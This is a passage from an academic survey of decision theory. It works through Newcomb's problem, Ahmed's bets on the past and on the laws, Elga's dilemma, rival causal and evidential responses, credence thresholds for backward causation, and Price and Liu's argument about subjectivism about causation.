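Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever q is. Yet given determinism, P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. So she can be certain beforehand that she will lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1 and win a dollar if she takes Bet 2.

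Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2. Kment agrees, comparing Bet 1 to a bet that one is not making that very bet. But in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Wolfgang Schwarz reports that, so far as he has an intuition, raising the arm looks better. A convinced two-boxer can also say that the agent who loses a dollar on Bet 1 would have lost ten on Bet 2, since P was false. Someone who accepts this answer to "why aren't you rich?" in Newcomb's problem can accept it here.

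Joyce defends Bet 1 differently, in a version where the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argues that if it is true, one of the bets is not open to her and she has no choice to make, so she should evaluate the bets on the assumption that it is false. Kment tests this reasoning with a choice between betting on determinism and betting against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning implies that an agent who is almost sure of determinism should ignore the case in which it is true and bet against it, because that wins $1 rather than nothing if it is false.

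Ahmed's other case, Betting on the Laws, is harder to dismiss. A scientist is almost certain of a deterministic system of laws, L, and must either affirm or deny it in the conclusion of a paper. She cares only about writing the truth. Suppose that L is true and she affirms it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred. L would then have been false, so her denial would have been true. If L is true and she denies it, she is wrong, but she would also have been wrong to affirm it, because then a miracle would have made L false. Assuming that a false L would stay false whatever she wrote, the results are:

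| | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | right | right |
| L is true and she denies it | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | wrong | right |

Denying L is never worse and is sometimes better. Suppose her credence in L is 0.99 and she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny it. If being right counts as 1 and being wrong as 0, affirming has an expected score of 0.495 and denying has 0.505. The difference, 0.01, is her credence that L is false. So if CDT holds the past fixed, it recommends that she deny a theory she is 99% sure of. Schwarz was not persuaded by the bet on the past, but he considers this the real challenge.

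Keeping the laws fixed would solve both problems. The scientist would affirm L, and the bettor would take Bet 2, because yesterday's state of the universe would have been different had she chosen differently. But Kment found a bet that is also a problem for this rule. The payoffs are the same, but the proposition is now that the laws, combined with the state that the universe in fact had yesterday, make Bet 2 inevitable. "In fact" refers to yesterday's real state, even when she imagines a different past. The laws are fixed too, so the proposition has the same truth value for both options, and Bet 1 is again better by $9.

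### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no rule of a very general kind can avoid all of these results. Elga starts with two claims that a causal theorist would like to accept. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say that the theory is true. The second is that if taking two boxes causally dominates taking one, you must take two.

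The proof uses two cases. In both, the agent's credence in D, a deterministic theory, is above one half. In the first case, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by leaving her hand down, and she cares only about being right. In the second, her credences and options are the same, but she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gains a large amount M if H is true, and a small extra amount T if she leaves her hand down. These are the pay-offs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million being in the box.

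Elga shows that three premises are inconsistent:

- **Bet:** the first case is possible, and she should endorse D.
- **Two-box:** the second case is possible, and she should leave her hand down.
- **Suppositional:** some theory gives both verdicts by working out each option's expected value on the supposition that she takes it.

The last premise covers EDT and the versions of CDT from Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. They disagree about how to suppose an option, but Elga's proof requires only that the result be a set of probabilities in which the agent is certain to take that option. Let the probabilities be:

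| | H and D | H, not D | neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing she leaves it down | 0 | d | f | e |

The zeros mark contradictory combinations. If D is true, she raises her hand if and only if H is true.

Endorsing D is worth a, the probability that D is true if she raises her hand. Denying it is worth d + f, the probability that D is false if she leaves her hand down. Bet therefore requires

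a > d + f

In the second case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and leaving it down is worth Md + T. Two-box requires the second amount to be larger however small T is in comparison with M, which is possible only if

d ≥ a + b

So d is at least as large as a, by Two-box, and a is larger than d, by Bet. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

Elga also proves that no way of supposing her options can keep both H and D at their original probabilities. For example, say her credence in D is 0.9 and stays there under both options. If she supposes that she raises her hand, H must be true wherever D is, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. If she supposes that she doesn't, H must be false wherever D is true, so its probability is at most 0.1. She believes that she can influence neither the laws nor the state of the world in 1900, but she can't hold her opinions about both constant. As Schwarz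 explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, if determinism is true, facts outside the agent's control can logically imply a fact about her own choice.

Elga does not decide which premise to reject. An evidential theorist will readily reject Two-box. Adam Bales has some sympathy for rejecting Bet, because if laws are only summaries of what happens, a choice might influence which laws hold. One could also hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. That would require a principle for choosing which to hold fixed, and Elga thinks it would be hard to find one for decisions that combine the two bets.

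### Fusco on changing credences

Fusco rejects the assumption that the agent must use the same credences in both of Elga's cases. She begins with them, but her credences can change while she deliberates, because becoming more confident that she will choose an option is evidence about what the past was like. If deliberation changes her credences in her own acts, she can update the rest by Jeffrey conditionalization:

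P⁺(S) = Σ P⁺(A) × P(S | A)

Here P⁺ is her new credence, S is any proposition, and the sum is over her options A. As an act becomes more probable, it also becomes more probable that a good predictor expected it.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. She is 75% confident that it predicted she would stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she makes up her mind to stay, she grows more confident that the $10 is there.

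In a separate problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and she gets $5 if she goes to Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever the prediction. As she sets off, she grows less confident that she has the $20. She starts both problems with the same credences but stays in one and goes in the other, and by the time she acts, her credences in the two problems differ. Fusco thinks an agent can likewise raise her hand in Elga's first case and leave it down in the second. If someone offers her both cases at once, she faces a new decision whose payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in the two cases. This decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem only if T is larger than the prize for being right about D.

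This approach keeps the past independent of the choice. Fusco requires that if an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, supposing an act leaves the state's probability unchanged. The agent's opinion about the prediction may shift as she deliberates, but at each moment she uses the same opinion to evaluate both options.

It isn't clear that this solves the bet on the laws. If the requirement applies to H, then H has the same probability under both suppositions, so a + b = d. Then a is never greater than d + f, and endorsing D is never better than denying it, whatever credences the agent has reached. The woman in New Jersey avoids this result because she can suppose that she takes the bus although the predictor expected her to stay. Elga's zeros rule out the corresponding supposition about H and D, and Fusco accepts those zeros for the sake of argument. Without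 them, the proof would fail even if the agent's credences never changed. Fusco says her approach need not answer Dorr's question about whether the past or the laws would have been different. That may be a reason for her to drop the zeros.

### Kment on unaffected facts

Kment argues that the agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not causally affect, including facts about the past and the laws. This seems to bring back Elga's problem, because under determinism those facts are compatible with only one option. Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. The agent discards every possibility in which those facts rule out the option, then considers how well the option would turn out in the rest.

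In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is possible only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Bet 2 is possible only if P is true, so it is worth $1, and she should take it. For the choice about the laws, Kment describes an agent who has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and makes her denial inevitable, 0.1 that L is true and makes her affirmation inevitable, and 0.3 that L is false and her choice is open. Affirming L is possible only in the last two situations, so her chance of being right if she affirms it is 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter. Denying L is possible only in the first and last, so her chance of being right if she denies it is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. She should therefore deny L, even though she is 70% confident that L is true. Kment considers this plausible on reflection, but many people who thought that Ahmed's scientist should obviously affirm L will find it hard to accept.

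Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the Predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence do not settle her choice, Kment's theory gives the same values as CDT, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If she is certain that they do settle it, the theory gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. When she is unsure, the theory averages the two evaluations. Because one-boxing's advantage under EDT is much larger than two-boxing's advantage under CDT, even a small credence that her choice is already settled can make one-boxing better. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, a credence slightly over 0.2% is enough.

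Kment considers the objection that the recommendation changes too abruptly. An agent who believes that the past gives her choice a 99.99% chance should take both boxes, while an agent who believes that the past guarantees her choice should take only one. Kment replies that the agent should assess each option on the assumption that it is possible, and that she can infer a great deal about the past from this assumption only if the past guarantees her choice.

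Under determinism, Kment's theory lets the probabilities of past events vary with the choice being evaluated. The probability that the million is in the box is 0.99 when the agent evaluates one-boxing and 0.01 when she evaluates two-boxing. But Kment does not claim that her choice causes the prediction, and the Newcomb examples stipulate that there is no backward causation. One can therefore accept that the prediction is causally independent of the choice and still recommend one-boxing, although Kment calls the resulting theory a hybrid of CDT and EDT.

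### Williamson and Sandgren on law-abiding choice

Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren think that the bet on the laws shows a fault in the usual account of counterfactuals, not in CDT. Gallow takes a similar view of some puzzles about foreknowledge in *Decision and foreknowledge*. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren point out that it sounds wrong to say that if someone had dropped a cup, the laws of physics or the big bang would have been different. They therefore hold both the past and the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might go that contain a contradiction. In this case, the past and the laws make it inevitable that the agent affirms L, but she denies it. The contradiction has to stay local, so that as much of the imagined world as possible looks like an ordinary one.

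If the laws are held fixed, affirming L would be right exactly when L is true. The scientist is 99% sure of L, so affirming it has an expected value of 0.99 and denying it has an expected value of 0.01. For readers who dislike impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren suggest reading the bet as being about whether L holds in the actual world, since that would not change if the scientist chose differently.

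Impossible worlds don't help with Betting on the Past, because they keep the past independent of the choice. P has the same truth value whichever bet the agent takes, so Bet 1 is still $9 better. Sandgren and Williamson deal with this case by adding a rule that, in deliberation, the agent gives no weight to outcomes she believes involve a violation of the laws. Winning Bet 1 would require P to be true, and in that case the past and the laws would have prevented her from taking it. She therefore ignores that outcome and values Bet 1 at −$1. Similarly, she ignores losing Bet 2 and values it at $1. Her conditionals still hold the past fixed, but the weights she gives to outcomes don't, because she assumes that P is false when evaluating Bet 1 and true when evaluating Bet 2.

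Kment objects that the rule discards whole outcomes, when it should discard particular ways of reaching them. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising her arm wins the agent $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and leaving it down wins her $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Both options can win or lose without breaking any law, so the rule discards nothing. If her credence in P is q, raising her arm is worth 0.6q + 0.4 and leaving it down is worth 0.6q, so the theory recommends raising it. But P is false if she raises her arm, so she would win only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she leaves it down, P is true, and she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6.

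Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, questions whether the theory recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson hope. A Predictor whose success the laws guarantee looks like a difficult case. Taking one box and finding it empty would then violate the laws, and so would taking both and finding the million. If the agent gives those outcomes no weight, she is left comparing $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both.

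## Calculating when the choice may cause the earlier prediction

Most of the philosophers who disagree about what to hold fixed agree that the choice does not cause the prediction, but an agent might be less sure. Leslie (1991) made the same point as Nozick, that there would be no paradox if the agent knew that taking one box caused the earlier prediction that she would do so. But causal decision theory works with credences, so much less than knowledge may be enough.

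### The threshold

The sums here apply Lewis's formula to his dependency hypotheses and are not taken from a published source. Let b be the agent's credence that the box is full only if she takes one box, because her choice causes the prediction. Let f be her credence that it is full whatever she does, and e her credence that it is empty whatever she does. Suppose these three add up to 1. Then:

- One-boxing: f × $1,000,000 + e × $0 + b × $1,000,000
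- Two-boxing: f × $1,001,000 + e × $1,000 + b × $1,000

Two-boxing brings the visible $1,000 under all three hypotheses, so its total is f × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Subtracting this from the first line gives

advantage of one-boxing = b × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing is better when b exceeds 0.001, however the agent divides the rest of her credence between a full box and an empty one. If b is 0.01, she expects $9,000 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing. If b is 0.0001, she expects $900 less.

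This assumes that the prediction always follows the choice. Suppose instead that the choice gives the matching prediction a chance of R. On that hypothesis, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, a difference of (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. On the other two hypotheses, one-boxing is $1,000 worse. Weighting these differences by b and 1 − b gives

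b × [(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000] − (1 − b) × $1,000 = b × (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

For any R above one half, one-boxing is therefore better when

b > 0.001 / (2R − 1)

| Accuracy R | Credence b at which the options are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.00125 |
| 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 0.5005 | 1 |

With an accuracy of 0.9, a credence above one in 800 is enough. The last row is the evidential threshold from Newcomb's original problem, because an agent certain of the causal link gets the same figures from CDT as from EDT. The low thresholds also depend on the prizes. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold at the same accuracy would be one in eight.

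Causal decision theory produces this result without modification. The agent still weights each dependency hypothesis by her unconditional credence in it, as Lewis required. She has only moved some credence to a hypothesis that his formula already covered.

The Predictor's record alone can't be her reason for moving it, since a common cause of the choice and the prediction would produce the same record. Her reason need not involve backward causation, though. Neal mentions that McKay wondered in 2004 whether someone in an apparent Newcomb case might have reason to believe in backward causation, but preferred to consider cheating. If an assistant secretly fills or empties the box after the agent chooses, the box is full only if she takes one box, as with backward causation. The same threshold therefore applies, and a suspicious person might easily think the chance of a trick was more than one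 in 800. Neal excludes this by requiring participants to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the set-up, which makes b zero.

### The bilking argument

An agent who thinks that backward causation is impossible should also set b to zero. The philosopher Max Black published the best-known argument for its impossibility, the bilking argument, in 1956. In his example, Houdini predicts how a coin will land, and he is nearly always right. But anyone who has heard the prediction can place the coin the other way up, or not toss it at all. The prediction has then happened without the later toss that supposedly caused it.

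In the Newcomb version of the argument, the agent looks in the opaque box first and then does the opposite of what the Predictor expected. She takes both boxes if she sees the million, and only the opaque box if it is empty. If she can do this whenever she likes, it is hard to see how her choice could have caused the box to be full or empty.

One of several replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a successful trick shows only that there was no backward causation on that occasion. In ordinary forward causation, too, something other than an event's usual cause can bring it about. This is true, but if people could defeat the prediction at will, it would be accurate only as long as they didn't try.

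Another reply is that anyone who tried to take both boxes after seeing the million would fail, perhaps through a slip of the hand or a change of mind. Black answered that if the agent can't do this, her choice seems to depend on what is in the box, whereas the believer in backward causation wants what is in the box to depend on her choice.

The argument is weaker when the agent can't discover the prediction before she chooses. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, credit this loophole to Michael Dummett and rely on it in a story adapted from Gibbard and Harper. A traveller at Aleppo airport holds a boarding pass for Damascus. She believes it is a law that she will meet Death at noon, and Death is already on the road to one of the two cities. She is still free to board or stay. Price and Weslake argue that, because the law guarantees the meeting, she can influence where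 Death went that morning by choosing where to go. They stipulate that she can't find out which way he is going, because otherwise she could go to the other city.

Newcomb's problem already contains this stipulation, because the opaque box keeps the agent from seeing what was predicted. The problem could hardly work without it. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that even a simple program can find out what it was predicted to do and then do something else. No Predictor could remain accurate against an agent who did this.

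Someone else's knowledge of what is in the boxes makes no difference unless the agent learns it too. George Schlesinger imagined a perfect judge who inspects the boxes before the agent chooses. If the judge tells her what is inside, she can defeat the prediction. Schlesinger thought that the judge's knowledge ruled out backward causation even if the judge stayed silent. According to the encyclopedia, it does not, because a silent judge gives the agent nothing to act on. Cavalcanti adds that a well-wisher who could see the money would advise taking both boxes in either case, so the advice would not reveal the contents. The bilking argument therefore gives the agent no reason to set b to zero as long as the box stays closed.

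### How much credence is reasonable

Lewis favored taking both boxes, but he would not rule out backward causation. In a passage that Price and Weslake quote, he refused to declare time travel or precognition "impossible a priori". He took the same view of tachyons, hypothetical faster-than-light particles that some physicists took seriously.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that theories of counterfactuals like Lewis's do not allow a choice to influence an earlier event. But Lewis kept the past fixed only because of contingent facts about our world. Price and Weslake report an argument by Elga that these facts include the universe's very orderly, low-entropy early state. If Elga is right, an agent's confidence that she cannot influence the prediction rests partly on a claim about the early universe.

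The saying that nobody can change the past doesn't rule out influencing an earlier prediction either. If an agent influences the prediction, her later choice is part of why the box was full all along. It doesn't turn an empty box into a full one. As the encyclopedia notes, causes that precede their effects don't change the future in that sense either; they only help to make it what it will be.

Still, an agent can accept that backward causation is possible and give it a credence below one in 800. The encyclopedia argues that backward causation requires future events to be as real as present ones, because something that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Many philosophers deny that future events are real. If this argument is correct, b cannot reasonably exceed the agent's credence that those philosophers are wrong.

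The evidence from physics is also uncertain. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb himself co-authored a 1970 paper arguing that no reinterpretation of a tachyonic time machine could remove its paradoxes. But nobody has found a tachyon. In a quantum experiment by Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues in 2000, one photon of each pair reached a detector 8 nanoseconds before its partner, and its behaviour seemed to depend on how its partner was later detected. David Ellerman objects that people who read the result this way wrongly assume that the first photon was already in a definite state before anyone measured it.

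A physicist who accepted backward causation among photons would still need a further reason to think that it links a person's choice to the contents of a box. An agent might therefore be several per cent confident that backward causation occurs in physics and still set b well below 0.001.

### Mackie and Schmidt on realising the problem

The philosopher J. L. Mackie asked in 1977 what situation could make Newcomb's problem real. He considered several explanations of the Predictor's success and concluded, in a passage that Neal quotes, that "no conceivable kind of situation" fits everything readers naturally take the problem to involve. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the player should do if the player's earlier character rigidly determines the choice, though he qualified this for cases where the link is looser. He accepted that backward causation would justify one-boxing but called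 it an "extravagant" assumption. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that Mackie covered every conceivable case.

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, complains that Mackie gave no argument against backward causation and just asserted that the player can't affect the box. In Schmidt's own case, a player finds two open boxes on the morning of his birthday, one with a cheque for £1,000 and one that looks empty. A note explains that the second box holds a cheque, too small for any human instrument to detect, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The player has one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it.

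The predictors are "dwarfs", whose bodies are made of particles far smaller than ours. Their universe is deterministic, and they can measure the particles in a human body precisely enough to calculate human behaviour 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate planetary orbits. They write the tiny cheque 24 hours before the player's minute runs out.

The dwarfs can't tell him what they wrote until after he has chosen. They can push our particles only slightly, and their pushes take at least 24 hours and one minute to grow into anything a person could notice. This delay prevents bilking. It also prevents a causal loop, because any influence of the choice on the dwarfs would reach back at most 24 hours, and a message from them would take at least a minute longer than that to reach him.

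Schmidt concedes that neither matter nor energy travels back in time from the choice to the cheque, so he has to explain why he thinks the story involves backward causation. Opponents will also object that the choice and the prediction have a common cause in the earlier arrangement of particles. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic universe any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the world, so by this test nothing would ever cause anything else.

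On the other side, Schmidt points out that the player leaves the £1,000 in order to have the million, and that a means normally causes its end. He also imagines robots that kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. He expects a court to convict a player who knew this and took the money anyway. A technician could explain the death by tracing particles, while most people would explain it by the player's greed. Schmidt considers both explanations legitimate but thinks the one citing greed is right for human purposes, and so recommends leaving the £1,000.

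The dwarfs' advice supports this conclusion less than it seems to. They advise the player to leave the £1,000, but they do so before making their prediction, and they say that advice would be futile afterwards. A causal theorist can agree with them, because advice given before the prediction can influence it in the ordinary way.

Ćirković and Cvetićanin, in *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, doubt that the dwarfs could make their predictions. Astronomers can ignore the stars when they calculate the motion of planets because the stars are so far away, but a person constantly interacts with nearby things, such as the bed he slept in and the dinner someone cooked for him. In Newtonian physics, where gravity acts instantly at any distance, the dwarfs would need data about the whole universe. If no influence travels faster than light, they need data only from within 24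 light-hours, but the most distant data would take 24 hours to arrive, leaving no time for the calculation.

Schmidt gives a partial answer in his appendix. He claims to have shown that, under reasonable conditions, sufficiently accurate local measurements make prediction possible in a Newtonian universe of point particles. But he admits that nobody has yet shown in detail that creatures like the dwarfs are possible.

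Ćirković and Cvetićanin also continue the trial by having the defence call a dwarf engineer who has predicted the jury's verdict and sealed it in an envelope. They argue that a guilty verdict would match the envelope and so show that the jurors were as bound by physics as the defendant, which seems to require an acquittal. But an acquittal would match the envelope too. A match in either case would show that the dwarfs can predict juries, and it is hard to see how that favours one verdict over the other.

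Neal objects more directly that he sees no backward causation in the story, in the ordinary sense of the term. He adds that if Schmidt's argument needs the one-minute limit, Schmidt's paper refutes itself, since it must have taken more than a minute to write. The limit seems unnecessary, because the dwarfs could give the player an hour and still make their prediction 24 hours before the deadline, too late to warn him. Peter Slezak accuses Schmidt of confusing actual causation with perceived causation. Schmidt would probably reject the charge, because he said at the start that he was treating causation as a practical concept in our language and not as a basic feature of reality.

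The player in this story knows how the prediction works, and further experiments wouldn't help him choose a value for b. If he uses "cause" as Neal does, b is zero and he should take the £1,000. If he uses the word as Schmidt does, b is close to one and he should leave the £1,000.

### Cavalcanti's quantum analogue

Cavalcanti looks for a version of the problem that a laboratory could actually run, and uses it to argue against CDT. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red button and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1. Bob has matching boxes in Brisbane, where Alice's friend Charlie presses buttons at random at the same moments. For each pair of boxes, Bob multiplies the numbers on the two marbles. He then averages the products for each combination of colours, with Alice's colour first, and calculates

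F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

Alice can take a safe $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if F is above 2.8. Nearly everyone who plays wins. Bob explains that the boxes predict which buttons people will press.

Suppose that each box already contains two numbered marbles. Call Alice's numbers x and Bob's y. For one pair of boxes, the formula becomes

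x(red) × [y(red) + y(green)] + x(green) × [y(red) − y(green)]

Bob's two numbers are either the same or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2. If the buttons people press are uncorrelated with the numbers, F can't average more than 2. An agent who is certain that she can't influence the numbers must ignore the correlation when she calculates causal expected utility, so she expects to lose and takes the $1,000.

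Physicists can produce the same results with entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even at a great distance. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Cavalcanti considers four causal hypotheses about why:

| Hypothesis | What it claims | Highest F in the causal calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | Nothing causes the correlations | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | A choice in one place influences a distant result | 2.83 |
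| Superdeterminism | The choices and the results have a common cause | 2 |
| Retrocausality | Later choices influence earlier states | 2.83 |

Let ε be Alice's credence in the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Her causal expectation for F is then at most

2ε + 2√2 × (1 − ε)

Alice's expectation is below 2√2 whenever ε is above zero. Cavalcanti concludes that Bob can always set the winning score between her expectation and the result quantum mechanics predicts. Alice will then refuse a game she would almost certainly win.

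The conclusion doesn't follow for a prize of this kind. Alice wins the million only if F passes the winning score, and each hypothesis applies to the whole row of boxes. With enough boxes, she is almost sure to win if either nonlocal causation or retrocausality is true, and almost sure to lose otherwise. Playing is worth about (1 − ε) × $1,000,000, so under CDT she should play unless ε is above 0.999. She needs a credence of only 0.001 that her choices have the required influence, as in Newcomb's problem with perfect tracking.

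Cavalcanti's argument works better with a ticket that pays F dollars. If ε is 0.1, Alice values the ticket at no more than about $2.75, so she would refuse to buy it for $2.80, although it would pay about $2.83. The causal theorist can still reply, as Lewis did in Newcomb's problem, that this game rewards irrationality. Cavalcanti notes that the bets causal theorists accepted would then reveal what they think causes quantum correlations, even though the hypotheses predict the same observations.

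The quantum game also has a physical safeguard against bilking. In the story, opening a box destroys its marbles, and in the laboratory version, the agent can't know the particles' hidden properties even in principle. Cavalcanti argues that if she could, she could use them to send signals faster than light, which could lead to inconsistent causal loops.

Cavalcanti also discusses whether agents may ignore very unlikely hypotheses, such as a referee's example that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. He replies that not drinking the tea is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. In Newcomb's problem, the opposite hypothesis is that the box is full only if the agent takes both. If that were true, the Predictor would usually be wrong. A good record is therefore evidence against this hypothesis and leaves little to cancel b.

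### Objections to backward causation as a solution

Backward causation may still be a poor way to resolve Newcomb's problem. Nozick set it aside and Neal's conditions exclude it, so an agent with a positive b is not facing quite the problem they described. This objection doesn't undermine the threshold, which is a result about CDT and applies to any agent who has doubts about the set-up.

A second objection is that backward causation creates a loop. Richard Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, where someone who keeps climbing returns to the start. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes backward causation from causal loops. A loop would also require the prediction to influence the choice. The closed box's contents affect how much money the agent receives but need not affect her decision.

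Critics also argue that if the choice causes the prediction, one-boxing is the only sensible option, so there is no real decision to make. But many ordinary decisions have one clearly best option and are still real decisions. A related worry is that the agent isn't free if her choice has already had its effect. According to the encyclopedia, however, it can be true today that she will make a particular choice tomorrow even if nothing today forces her to make it.

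The remaining objection is that backward causation is at least as controversial as Newcomb's problem, so it seems odd to use one to settle the other. This is a good reason not to present backward causation as the solution. But an agent in front of the boxes only has to judge whether her credence in backward causation is above or below about one in a thousand.

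## Deciding whether a reliable correlation counts as causation

An agent can compare her credence in backward causation with one in a thousand only if she knows what would count as backward causation. As in Schmidt's dwarf example, that can depend on what she means by "cause", which CDT doesn't define.

Huw Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that the agent's own evidence determines whether the correlation counts as causation. If taking one box makes the million more probable from her point of view as the person choosing, then the million depends causally on her choice. On this account, a causal theorist should take one box, and Newcomb's problem no longer divides CDT from EDT.

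### A word that keeps bills away

Michael Dummett came close to this view in two papers, from 1954 and 1964, about whether it can make sense to do something in order to bring about an earlier event. In his example, a man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying it.

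One could object that the envelope either already contains a bill or doesn't, so saying the word is useless or unnecessary. Dummett replied that the man can believe that saying the word prevented anyone from sending him a bill the day before, without believing that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend.

In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging the man tuppence each time he says the word. Whether or not the envelope contains a bill, he would save tuppence by keeping quiet, just as taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000 whatever the Predictor did. But as long as he pays to say the word, he gets no bills.

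Dummett's advice stayed the same between 1954 and 1964, but his terminology changed. In 1954 he held that a cause starts a process and that its effects are simultaneous with it or come later. An effect therefore couldn't precede its cause, so he called the link between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal". By 1964 he had dropped the "quasi" and wrote about backward causation. The difference matters to a causal theorist, who should keep quiet if the link is only quasi-causal and pay the tuppence if it is causal.

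### The dilemma

Price and Liu develop this difficulty into a dilemma for CDT. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. CDT recommends paying to say the word if it prevents bills, and keeping quiet if it doesn't. So it needs a verdict on causation before it can give any advice.
2. People can disagree about that verdict even if they agree about every envelope, past and future.
3. CDT cannot settle the disagreement, because it takes causal beliefs as given. The causal theorist needs some criterion for calling a correlation causal.
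4. Suppose her criterion is rational action, so that A causes B if, other things being equal, it would be rational for someone who wanted B to do A. This is subjectivism about causation. But then "the causal structure cannot be resolved while rational action is in dispute", and it would be circular to settle what is rational by asking what causes what. That presumably leaves the evidential theorist's account of rationality. Either CDT then agrees completely with EDT, or EDT takes precedence where they differ.
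5. Suppose instead that her criterion is independent of rational action, such as a rule that causes never come after their effects. This is objectivism about causation. CDT can still disagree with EDT, but she must explain why someone deciding what to do should always respect that criterion. Otherwise it is "simply mysterious why causation so construed should constrain rational action".

The argument has a gap at the "presumably" in the fourth step. A causal theorist might judge what is rational by a test that doesn't mention causes, such as what a well-wisher who can see the money would advise. The well-wisher would always advise taking both boxes. If this test settles what is rational, subjectivism implies that the choice does not cause the prediction, and the causal theorist still takes both boxes. Subjectivism therefore leads to EDT only if one already judges rationality as an evidential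 theorist does.

The causal theorist may appeal to counterfactuals to escape the dilemma. She says that if the man had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill, and he would be tuppence richer. Dummett considered this kind of reply in 1986, in a story about a psychologist who has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes. Smith opens both and gets £20, while Jones opens one and gets £1,000. Smith says that if he had opened only one, he would have got just £10. Jones answers that the psychologist would then have put £1,000 in each.

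Dummett thought Smith was probably right about how people ordinarily use such sentences, but that nothing followed about what it is rational to do. Price and Liu think he conceded too much. Jones is certainly supposing a different past. But to dismiss Jones's claim as a backtracking counterfactual, in the sense that matters to her, the causal theorist has to assume the very point in dispute, that the choice doesn't cause what the psychologist did. If she says the past must stay fixed because it is past, she again has to explain why a rule about dates should govern deliberation.

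Subjectivism need not count every correlation as causation. Suppose a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Giving up cigarettes wouldn't remove the gene. Price and Liu point out that people who give up only to lower their risk have the gene as often as smokers do, so they get cancer at the same rate and miss the pleasure of smoking. A sensible evidential theorist would therefore keep smoking, and a subjectivist would agree that giving up doesn't prevent cancer.

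In effect, they ask whether people who act on a correlation do better in the long run than people who ignore it. People who take one box do better, but people who give up smoking don't. One can apply this test without first deciding what causes what.

### Chance and crystal balls

Before his work with Liu, Price had used Lewis's treatment of chance to argue for subjectivism. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, an agent who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. Someone who trusts the ball and sees tails would be foolish to take an even bet on heads, even if the coin is fair. Lewis thought the connection between chance and reasonable belief was essential to understanding chance. Price thinks causation has a similar connection with reasonable action.

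To show that Lewis's views conflict, Price imagines that God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

If she goes by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Then Satan, who can see the future, truthfully tells her that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50, so Lewis's exception favours tails.

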